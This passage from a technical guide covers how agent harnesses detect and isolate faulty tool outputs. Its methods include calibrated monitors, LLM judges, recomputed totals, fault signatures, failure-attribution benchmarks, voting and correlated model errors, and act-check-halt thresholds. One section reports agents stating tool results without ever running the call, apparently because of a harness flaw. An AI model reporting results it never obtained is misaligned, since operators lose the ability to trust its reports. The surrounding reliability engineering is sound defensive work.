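A threshold set on one agent may not work for another. Dubey calibrated the monitor on runs by Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. The AUROC fell to 0.527, close to guessing, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC was 0.885. The method therefore works for both models, but Qwen's baseline for normal behaviour does not transfer to Llama. Similarly, when Kumar and colleagues replaced the planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. Operators who change models every few months would have to collect new healthy runs each time.

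One alternative is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested this in simulation on models that control robots. Across sets of tasks, the false-alarm rate ranged from 8.2% to 23.2% with a fixed threshold, and from 8.2% to 8.9% with a threshold updated after each successful run. However, when several changes coincided and failures became frequent, the false-alarm rate with the updated threshold rose to between 19% and 37%.

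Updating the threshold only after successful runs was essential. On one set of tasks, updating it after every run cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% but also cut the share of failures flagged from 94.1% to 29.4%. Failed runs had entered the record of what was normal, so many later failures no longer stood out. Silent faults are a serious problem for this approach, because an operator who doesn't know that a tool returned a wrong value will record the run as a success, and the threshold will adapt to the fault.

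### Judges and recomputed totals

Many developers instead ask a second language model to judge each step or run. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this role on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures and raised false alarms on 5.2% of healthy cases. At those rates, if 2% of cases were faulty, fewer than one in five of its alarms would indicate a real failure. Gemini caught all 21 cases in which the agent had changed its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted content. The behavioural monitor caught all the corrupted content in the same runs, probably because this corruption disturbed the text more than a wrong document does.

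Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model by late 2026, and a newer one might do better, but even a capable judge often lacks the evidence it needs when it is given only the transcript. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service tasks, success depended on the final state of a database, and a failed run could end as politely as a successful one. Their judge, a Mistral model, labeled 99% of runs as failures. The judge that Dip and colleagues tested had the results of the count check, which may explain its higher detection rate.

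For some tasks, ordinary code can replace the judge. If the agent has to report a total, Dubey's program recalculates it from the returns the agent received and compares the result with the agent's figure. Another check tests whether the agent made every call the task requires. Neither check needs a threshold or calibration. The table compares them with the behavioural monitor on the same runs.

| Method | Failures detected | False alarms |
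|---|---|---|
| Behavioural monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 healthy runs |
| Recalculated totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so the comparison favours them. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, recalculating totals caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%. Again, there were no false alarms, this time on 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms in the 127 healthy runs across both sets is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The checks suit only tasks in which the returns determine the answer and someone can list the necessary calls.

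Recalculating a total from the tool outputs can show that the agent's total doesn't match them, but not that the outputs themselves are wrong. Suppose a flight costs $250 and a hotel room $180, but the hotel service returns $80. The agent reports $330, and its answer passes because the checking program adds the same two outputs. An agent that recognised the error and reported the correct total of $430 would fail the check.

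Dubey's remaining check does examine the tools, by comparing each output with the formats its tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and 46% of runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step of the fault. But a hotel price of $80 is in a valid format, so this check would pass it too.

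## Finding which source is at fault

Comparing two sources can show that something is wrong without showing which source is at fault. Suppose an agent reads 31°C from one greenhouse thermometer and 22°C from another beside it. At least one reading is wrong, but an error in either thermometer could produce the same 9-degree gap. To isolate the fault, the agent needs further readings or tests that give different results for different faults.

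### Fault signatures

With a third thermometer, the agent can calculate three residuals, each affected by errors in two of the thermometers but not by an error in the other one.

| Wrong thermometer | A − B | B − C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large | Zero | Large |
| B | Large | Large | Zero |
| C | Zero | Large | Large |

If A reads 31 and the other two read 22, the residuals are 9, 0 and 9, which is the pattern for a fault in A. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) calls this pattern the signature of a fault. Isolating a fault means matching the observed pattern to a signature, so it works only if every fault has a different signature.

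The third residual, A − C, is the sum of the other two, but it helps when an error is close to the alarm threshold. Suppose B is slightly wrong, and noise pushes A − B just over the threshold while B − C stays just under it. With only those two residuals, the agent would see the signature of A and blame the wrong thermometer. With the third, it also sees that A − C is below the threshold. No signature in the table has only one large residual, so the agent can tell that the result is inconclusive.

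### Checks that ignore one suspect

*Structured Fault Diagnosis in Mildly Nonlinear Systems* (Gertler and Staroswiecki, 2002) explains the general method. One residual may be enough to detect any fault in a machine, but isolating the fault requires a set of residuals, each designed to respond to some faults but not others. Engineers call these structured residuals.

The water tank from the earlier example had four readings of three unknown quantities, which gave only one residual. Suppose the engineer adds a pressure sensor that also measures the final level. The gauge shows 350 litres, the pressure sensor shows 420, and the starting level and the two flows also imply 420.

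| Residual | Value in litres | Readings it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge minus the level implied by the flows | −70 | Pressure sensor |
| Pressure sensor minus gauge | 70 | Starting level and both flow meters |
| Pressure sensor minus the level implied by the flows | 0 | The gauge's final reading |

Only the residual computed without the gauge's final reading is zero. If a single reading is wrong, it must be the gauge's final one.

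In a parity relation, the engineer chooses weights V so that VH = 0. To make the residual also ignore a particular fault f, the engineer requires Vf = 0, which for a fault in one sensor means setting that sensor's weight to zero. Each condition uses up one reading, so with n unknown quantities and q sensors to ignore, the engineer needs at least n + q + 1 readings, which is five for the tank.

The five readings still cannot separate every fault. An inlet meter that reads too low, an outlet meter that reads too high and a wrong starting level all leave the second residual at zero and disturb the other two. Gertler and Staroswiecki point out that no calculation can isolate two faults whose effects are proportional to each other. Separating them requires another measurement. A tutorial for the Fault Diagnosis Toolbox, a program for designing such checks, gives the example of an electric motor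 with sensors for current, speed and torque. Those three sensors are not enough to tell a fault in the motor's resistance from a fault in the current sensor, but adding a second current sensor makes it possible to isolate all four possible faults.

### When two sources are wrong

The signature tables assume that only one source is faulty. If thermometers A and B are both wrong by different amounts, all three residuals are large. The agent can tell that more than one thermometer has failed but not which ones, because any two thermometers that are wrong by different amounts give the same pattern.

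The result is worse if A and B are wrong by the same amount, perhaps because both are in direct sunlight. Then A − B is zero and the other two residuals are large, just as they would be if C were faulty, so the agent would reject C's reading, the only correct one.

Most diagnostic systems assume that only one fault occurs at a time. *Double Fault Distinguishability in Linear Systems* (Kościelny and Łabęda-Grudziak, 2013) calls this assumption disputable for large industrial plants. A plant with n possible faults has 2^n combinations of them, or 1,024 for ten faults. The paper's method uses the size of each residual, not only whether it is large. If each fault pushes three residuals in a known direction, each pair of faults defines a plane, and the engineer looks for the pair whose plane is closest to the observed residuals.

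This separates many pairs of faults that share a signature, but it cannot separate those of the three thermometers. Their residual A − C is always the sum of the other two, so every pair of faults defines the same plane. The method also requires the engineer to know how strongly each fault affects each residual, which an agent's operator rarely knows for a search engine or a database.

### The suspects behind a tool result

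A tool's result can look wrong to an agent because of a fault in the agent's request, the tool, the data behind the tool or the agent's own expectation. The harness should first check its log, because the call may never have run. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined runs by 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Agents reported tool results without having executed any call in up to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The main cause was a flaw in the harness. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same turn, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call.

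The log should also record the request the agent wrote separately from the request the harness ran. In a second experiment, Gurram changed one argument of the agent's first call after the model had written it, for example from London to Manchester in a weather request. The new value was valid, so the tool correctly answered a request the model had not made, and testing the tool would not have revealed the fault. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the change raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. The starting rate was high partly because the harness did not show models the names of the tools' parameters. In pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

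### A sequence of tests

Without equations to derive fault signatures from, an agent can choose tests whose results would differ depending on which fault is present. Suppose it asks the sample catalogue for tumour records that have passed quality control, and the count is higher than it expected. The table shows how each of five possible explanations would affect four tests, assuming that only one explanation is true and the records are not changing.

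| What is wrong | Does repeating the call change the count? | Is the answer to a known question wrong? | Does changing the condition leave the count unchanged? | Does an independent source disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request misnames the condition | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The tool had a temporary fault | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The tool doubles every count | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The quality-control labels are out of date | No | No | No | Yes |
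| The agent's expectation | No | No | No | No |

The agent can **repeat the call**. If the count changes, at least one result was wrong, so the error isn't only in the agent's expectation. If the count stays the same, the agent can rule out only a fault that clears between calls. The harness should repeat only calls that read data, since repeating a purchase, for example, may buy the item twice.

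The agent can test the tool with a question whose answer is already known. For example, it could ask for the total number of records, which the operator knows to be 400. If the total is wrong, the fault is in the tool or its data, not in the original request or the agent's expectation. A correct total rules out faults that affect every count, such as doubling, but not a fault limited to one condition. A better question would apply the original request's condition to a small batch that someone has already counted.

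The agent can run the value-swap check described earlier, changing one argument from "passed" to "failed". If the count stays the same, the service's published parameter list may show whether the agent used the wrong parameter name. If the count changes, the service is applying the condition, but possibly to wrong labels.

**The agent can get the same fact by another route.** The laboratory's own register could supply the count. If it agrees with the catalogue, the request, tool and data are probably sound, and the agent should revise its expectation. If it disagrees, one of the two routes is wrong, and the agent can apply the earlier tests to both. The second route must not share the part suspected of being faulty. Downloading the catalogue's records and counting them would test its counting function, but would rely on the same outdated labels.

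When a tool has calculated something from inputs that the agent can see, the agent can **recompute the result** itself. If the two results match, the arithmetic is sound, but the inputs may still be wrong. If they differ, either calculation may contain the mistake, so for long calculations the harness should run a second program instead of relying on the model's arithmetic.

The agent can stop investigating once all the remaining explanations call for the same action. For example, if it can use a reliable register instead of the catalogue, it does not need to know whether the catalogue's software or its data is at fault.

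There is some evidence that running tests helps a language model assign blame. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which decides whether a programming task failed because of the agent or a defect in the task. Its best version, which could run code and tests in a sandbox, agreed with human reviewers at a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the reviewers themselves. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But being able to run code did not help every model, and weaker models too often blamed the task for the agent's failures. An agent diagnosing its own tool calls might have the same bias, which is a good reason to test the request as well as the tool.

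### Locating faults in recorded runs

Often nobody looks for a fault until the run is over. The only evidence then is the trace, a record of the run's calls, messages and timings. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing how well models diagnose faults from traces. Its 275 traces come from five multi-agent applications, including a database assistant and a book writer. There are 25 traces for each of ten types of injected fault, and 25 without a fault. The researchers removed all signs of the injection and asked five language models to name the fault type and the component responsible.

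The best of them, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the correct fault type first in 24.8% of faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of the traces that had a component to identify, and got both right in 22%. The table shows how often its top three guesses included the correct type.

| Fault | Traces with the correct type in the top three |
|---|---|
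| A tool returns an error | 24 of 25 |
| A call to another agent times out | 23 of 25 |
| A tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 of 25 |
| A tool returns altered content | 4 of 25 |
| A call goes to the wrong tool | 3 of 25 |
| An agent repeats the same call at least three times | 2 of 25 |

Explicit errors are again easy to diagnose, and altered content is very hard. The result for repeated calls suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the choice of method. The version of the trace given to the model included the number of identical calls, so a short program could flag high counts, with exceptions for routine polling. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a program.

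Adding a trace from a healthy run of the same task raised one Qwen model's recognition of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35, but recognition of altered content fell by 5 to 15 points across the models tested. A model can compare two durations directly, but two different texts may both be plausible, and comparing them doesn't show which is true. The models could only read the traces and couldn't query the suspect tool again, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they would isolate faults with the tests described above.

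In a related problem called failure attribution, a program reads a failed run and identifies the agent and step responsible. The best results on Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, were 53.5% accuracy for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step. *AgenTracer* later trained a small model on failures labelled by replaying runs with changes. The model outperformed much larger general models by up to 18.18%.

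In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy to 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Their program works out which earlier outputs each step used, lists suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. It then picks the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. With the same language model, the three methods from the original benchmark found the step between 17.9% and 31.5% of the time, so newer models explain only part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues kept the same list of suspicious steps but removed the links showing how errors spread, step accuracy fell to 40.2%.

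One of their examples shows why these links help. An agent had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings and answered five instead of six. A browsing agent had retrieved one ranking at step 12, and another agent compared the two lists at step 16. The retrieved table was correct and included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place. The agent comparing the lists had skipped it and used the eleventh film instead. Someone who saw only the wrong total might have blamed the search.

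In long runs of 33 to 130 steps, the program found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Its step accuracy reached 80.3% on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, but that benchmark is easier. Simply asking the same model to read the whole run and name the step scored 69.7% there, compared with 17.9% on the older benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the newer benchmark's 12,326 failures were made by adding one error to a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed, whereas a real failure may have several causes, or none that stands out.

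A method can also score well without diagnosing the fault. In three sets of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of those agents had given up while success was still possible, and by convention the step where they stopped is labeled as the fault. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 11.1% contained a step that made success impossible, and the rule did little better than chance on failures of that kind. Rules based only on a step's position do much worse on Who&When, where the best score about 16% and 12% on the two parts, compared with the 52.7% that Deng and colleagues reached on both parts together.

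On both kinds of benchmark, programs can narrow down the possible sources of a fault but can't reliably identify the one responsible. Even the best program gets the faulty step wrong in nearly half of the Who&When runs, so an operator should test a tool before suspending it on this evidence.

### Removing what the fault has affected

By the time the operator or the harness identifies a bad value, the agent may already have used it. Suppose the catalogue returned a count of 120 usable tumour samples when the correct count was 30. The agent divided 120 by the catalogue's 400 records, concluded that 30% were usable tumour samples, and saved that percentage in its memory for later tasks. Correcting only the count would leave the false percentage in memory.

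The harness can find such conclusions if it has recorded what each one came from. In the system described in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026), each tool result, memory entry and message listed the earlier items it depended on. A program can follow these links forward from the bad value and mark everything it reaches. In the example, it would mark the percentage and the memory entry but not the total of 400, which came from a separate query.

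An agent's behaviour is a poor substitute for these records. Mazhar and colleagues corrupted information extracted from files, for example by swapping table columns, and compared 614 such runs with clean runs of the same tasks. In 15.3% of the corrupted runs, the agents followed roughly the usual steps at close to the usual cost but gave a wrong answer. In another 40.3%, they took a noticeably different route but still answered correctly. An operator who looked only for unusual behaviour would have discarded many correct answers and kept some wrong ones.

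The links may be incomplete, because any text a model reads can influence it, even text it never refers to. Missing a link is worse than including an unnecessary one, because it leaves a false conclusion in place rather than just making the agent repeat some work. When the links are uncertain, it is therefore safer to discard everything the agent concluded after reading the bad value and restart from the last point before it. The harness must also remove the bad value from both memory and the text the model reads on its next turn. Otherwise the model will see the value again and may draw the same conclusion.

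### Suspending a tool and readmitting it

Suspending a tool keeps the fault from spreading further. The suspension should be as narrow as the diagnosis allows. If the catalogue misapplies only the quality-control condition, agents can still use it for counts that don't involve that condition. If the tests cannot show which queries are affected, the harness has to suspend the whole tool. The suspension should also cover other agents that use the tool, and the operator should trace what those agents did with its earlier results.

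Before readmitting the tool, the harness should repeat the query that exposed the fault and run related queries whose answers the operator knows. Checking that the service is running is not enough, because the catalogue returned a success code throughout. For a persistent fault, such as a misnamed condition, a few queries will show whether the correction worked.

Ruling out an intermittent fault takes many more tests than ruling out a constant one. If a tool returns a wrong value on a fraction p of calls, independently each time, it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time would pass five tests 59% of the time. The harness would need 29 tests to bring that chance below 5%, and 299 for a tool that is wrong 1% of the time. Even a long series of tests run at once can miss faults that come in bursts, so the harness should spread the tests over time and keep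 checking some results after it readmits the tool.

If the vendor has changed the tool, the operator should collect new clean examples for any learned rules, leaving out results from the period of the fault.

Suspending the tool also tests the diagnosis. If the same discrepancies continue while the tool is out of use, something else is causing at least some of them. The operator should then reconsider the other possible causes, including the sources whose outputs matched each other but not the tool's.

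## Second readings, second sources and voting

An agent that doubts a returned result can repeat the call, retrieve the same data another way, or consult a source that gets its data from somewhere else. For example, if it doubts the sample catalogue's count of 120, it could send the same query again, download the records and count them, or check the laboratory's own register.

### Repeating a call and taking another route

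In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) measured how much agents gain from looking at the same data again. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, contains questions about small tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. In the corrupted version of a task, a program intercepts and alters a tool's output, for example by assigning the top figure of $450,000 to Store A instead of Store B. The table stays the same, so an agent can find the right answer by rereading the rows. The main test ran 118 tasks with and without corruption, using a GPT model in three agent frameworks. The agents solved 92% to 99% of the tasks without corruption and 59% to 67% with it, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points depending on the framework.

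Tao and Yin then compared four procedures on the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Three of them run the agent twice and keep the second answer.

| Procedure | What the second run receives | Success with corruption | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | There is no second run | 89% | 16.9 s |
| Double-pass | The question only | 100% | 35.9 s |
| Verification-only | The question, the first answer and an instruction to check it | 90% | 33.6 s |
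| Generic Guard | The same, with a checklist of common errors in both runs | 97% | 39.8 s |

Starting again worked best, probably because only the first suitable tool output was corrupted, so the second run could read correct data whether or not it was looking for errors. Verification-only's low score is less reliable, because the scoring program often marked its correct answers wrong. On 20 tasks that people also judged, the program gave Verification-only 80% and the people gave it 100%, the same as Double-pass. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent does worse when it sees the earlier answer.

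In a separate experiment, Tao and Yin controlled what the second attempt received. They used 24 questions about public tables on penguins, cars and bicycle hire, and ran each second attempt twice. With a correct return, agents that started afresh were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. With a corrupted return, both groups were wrong every time. The program falsified only the figure the question asked for, so an agent given a wrong mean could have requested the sum and the count and calculated the mean itself. None of the agents with corrupted returns successfully used this kind of workaround.

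Tao and Yin also corrupted later returns, with probabilities from 25% to 100%. The false value reached the agent in 1,054 of 1,572 runs, and in 101 of these the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of the 101, every relevant check returned corrupted data. In the other 23, at least one check returned clean data, but the scoring program could find the correct answer in only one of those clean returns. In most of the 101 runs, therefore, checking gave the agent nothing that would correct the false value.

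ToxicBench can't measure the value of an independent source, because every check in its tasks relies on the same files and would repeat any error in them.

### The arithmetic of voting

With several sources, the harness can take a vote. Suppose three sources answer a question, each is right with probability R, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability R³. Exactly two are right with probability 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three could be the wrong one. The majority is right in both cases:

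R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

If R is 0.9, the formula gives 0.972, so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Some of that 2.8% does no harm, since two wrong sources may disagree with each other and leave no majority. If R is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 and voting gains nothing. Below 0.5, voting makes things worse. For example, sources that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

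Now suppose that half of each source's errors are shared, for example because all three sources copy an outdated table that makes them all wrong 5% of the time. In the remaining 95% of cases, each source errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then right with probability 0.95 × 0.992, or about 94.2%, and adding more sources barely raises that figure.

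| Number of sources | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 95.0% |

Shared errors also weaken the evidence from two sources that agree. Suppose each source is wrong 10% of the time, and each wrong answer is one of ten wrong values chosen at random. If the sources' errors are independent, only about one agreement in 800 is wrong, because two sources rarely give the same wrong value. If half of their errors are shared and produce the same value, about one agreement in 18 is wrong.

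### Combining numbers, ranges and text

A majority vote works well for answers that can match exactly, such as a label, a yes or no, or a count from a stable database. Measurements rarely match exactly even when every sensor works, so engineers often take the median, or middle value. If three thermometers read 22.0, 22.4 and 31.0°C, the median is 22.4°C, while the mean is 25.1°C, which is far from every reading. If fewer than half of the readings are wrong, the median lies within the range of the correct ones.

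If the sensors have known margins of error, the harness can treat each reading as a range. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a method for combining these ranges. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The method returns the smallest range that contains every value meeting this condition. Suppose five thermometers give 18–22, 19–23, 20–24, 21–25 and 21–30°C, and at most one is wrong. Every value from 21 to 23 lies in at least four of the ranges, so the true temperature is between 21 and 23°C. Computers use a refined version of this method to set their clocks from several time servers.

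Brooks and Iyengar's algorithm also counts how many ranges contain each value, but it gives more weight to the values that the most ranges contain. In the example, all five ranges overlap between 21 and 22, so its estimate is pulled toward that interval. According to *Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026), the algorithm tolerates arbitrary faults, including deliberately false readings, in fewer than a third of the sensors. A related method in *Functional Characterization of Fault Tolerant Integration in Distributed Sensor Networks* (1991) narrows Marzullo's range considerably in most cases with many sensors.

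Text is harder to combine, because two answers can state the same fact in different words or differ only in the word that matters. "Store A earned $450,000" and "Store B earned $450,000" are nearly identical, but they name different stores. A harness can avoid some of this difficulty by asking each source for one field, such as the store's name, and comparing only that.

A program that matches answers can fail to recognise a correct one even when it has the right answer to compare with. Tao and Yin's original scoring program missed 64 of 193 answers that people judged correct, and the revised program missed 8 of 184 in a new sample. A voting program with the same weakness would report disagreements that don't exist, and the agent would then look for faults in working tools.

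### Programs that fail together

In a common-cause failure, several sources go wrong together because they share a component, a supplier or a condition. For example, two thermometers in direct sunlight can both read too high. Aircraft systems have rejected a correct sensor because two faulty ones agreed. The assumption that failures are independent is easier to defend for parts that wear out than for mistakes in design. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* uses this contrast to question whether voting works as well for software as for hardware.

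The best-known test of independence in software is Knight and Leveson's 1986 study, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all used the same function to compare decimal numbers, because rounding differences in an earlier experiment had made correct programs appear to disagree.

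Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain these faults. Some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone. The experiment covered only one problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than the formula for independent errors predicts,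 not that it is useless.

Developers can't easily avoid this uncertainty by testing for independence. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion runs, and confirming such a low rate would take tens of billions of tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

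*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas independent errors would have produced about 115 such cases. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

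Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting could not remove the shared errors. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the 419 joint failures that Ron and colleagues found among the programs in each language.

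### Correlated errors among language models

An agent can easily get a second opinion from another company's model, but the two models may make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best available models doesn't make their errors independent.

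Later studies found the same problem in other kinds of work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. An operator would need questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

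Statisticians can express such correlation as an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. n_eff equals n if the errors are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are identical, however many models vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the equivalent above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

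Ambiguous sentences may account for some of these shared errors, but they are not the main cause. Kohli took the right answers from the majority of 100 people, who were divided on some sentences. Where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes them worth about 1.4 independent judges. Weaker open-weight models made different mistakes. A panel of eleven models, six leading and five weaker, was worth 3.8 independent judges.

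However, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, because independent votes don't help much if they are often wrong. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3% against their 68.0%. The effective number therefore measures how much separate evidence a panel provides but doesn't predict how often its vote will be right. An operator has to measure accuracy directly on examples with known answers, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

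### Copied pages and shared evidence

Search results can share errors because one page copies another. If ten websites repeat a figure from the same press release, the agent has one source, and the formula for the effective number gives 1. The agent should trace citations back to where the figure first appeared and count the origins instead of the pages. Identical wording suggests copying, and an identical mistake is stronger evidence of it, because independent writers rarely make the same unusual mistake. Databases copy each other too, so if the laboratory's register imports the catalogue's records every night, it will reproduce the catalogue's errors.

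A panel of models has the same weakness if every member reads the same tool or sensor output. When Yang and colleagues planted plausible wrong answers in search results, models usually adopted them, so a panel of such models would often vote for the wrong answer. Having each member search separately helps only if the searches lead to different original sources. A panel is more useful for checking how the agent used the evidence, such as whether its conclusion follows from the page it cites.

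### When a second source is worth its cost

The value of a second source depends on how often returns are wrong, how many of those errors the source would expose, and how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose 2% of returns are wrong, a second source would expose 80% of them, and each wrong answer costs $50 to put right. The source then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $50, or $0.80 per call. If it shares half of the errors it was expected to expose, it saves only $0.40. The net saving is this amount minus the price of the extra call and the cost of investigating disagreements in which the original return was correct.

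The second source should differ from the first in whatever is most likely to fail, so an agent checking for stale or mislabelled data needs a source with a different origin. That source doesn't have to be precise. A technician who remembers processing about 30 usable tumour samples gives the agent a better reason to doubt a catalogue count of 120 than an exact copy of the catalogue would.

A harness can also save money by calling a third source only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't change the majority when they agree. With yes-or-no questions and independent sources that are each right 90% of the time, the first two agree 82% of the time. The harness then makes 2.18 calls on average instead of three, and the majority is still right 97.2% of the time.

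Two sources are enough if the system has a safe state to fall back on, because it then doesn't have to work out which source is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between their results turned the signals red. On the Airbus A310, a lasting difference between two programs disconnected control of the wing slats and flaps, and backup procedures let the crew continue the flight and land.

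## Warn, withhold, repair or halt

The Gothenburg signals turned red whenever the two programs disagreed, because a stopped train is safe. An agent rarely has such a simple fallback. Suppose it queries the sample catalogue for the number of tumour records that have passed quality control, and the result, 120, fails a check. The harness can give the model the number with a warning or withhold it from the model. It can try to get a better number by repeating the call, using another tool or recalculating the count. It can also stop the task, or let the agent finish only the parts that don't need the count. The best choice depends on how likely the count is to be wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

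### When to act, check or halt

Let p be the probability that a return is wrong, given everything the harness knows about it. Suppose that acting on a wrong value causes a loss of 1,000, halting a loss of 20 and a check a loss of 2. If the check is perfect, and the agent halts whenever the check finds an error, the expected losses are:

- Act: 1,000p
- Check: 2 + 20p
- Halt: 20

Acting has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.2%, because 1,000p is then less than 2 + 20p. Checking has the lowest expected loss from there until p reaches 90%, where 2 + 20p equals 20. Above 90%, the agent should halt without checking, because the check would almost certainly confirm the error. If no check is available, the agent should act when p is below 2% and halt when it is higher.

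Real checks miss some errors and flag some correct values. If a check catches a share D of wrong values and flags a share F of correct ones, and acting on a wrong value causes a loss of L, the expected loss from checking is:

2 + p(20D + L(1 − D)) + (1 − p)(20F)

The table compares a perfect check with one that catches 80% of wrong values and flags 5% of correct ones. A loss of 50 might represent an easily corrected wrong figure in a draft, and a loss of 100,000 might represent a large payment that nobody can reverse.

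| Loss from acting on a wrong value | Check | Act if p is below | Halt if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Perfect | 6.7% | 90% |
| 50 | Imperfect | 12% | 68% |
| 1,000 | Perfect | 0.20% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Imperfect | 0.38% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 | Perfect | 0.002% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Imperfect | 0.004% | 0.085% |

With a perfect check, no wrong value gets through, so the upper limit stays at 90% however serious the mistake would be. The imperfect check misses one wrong value in five. An agent with only this check should halt before the irreversible payment even if the chance of an error is one in a thousand.

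The harness can estimate p from the tool's failure rate and its detectors' outputs. If 2% of returns are wrong, an alarm from the learned rules described earlier raises p to about 54%, so the agent should run a reliable check if one exists. A return that passes those rules still has a p of about 0.42%. With a loss of 1,000, that is high enough to justify a reliable check that uses few resources, even when the return looks normal. A failed exact check usually puts p close to 100%, so the agent should look for another route or halt.

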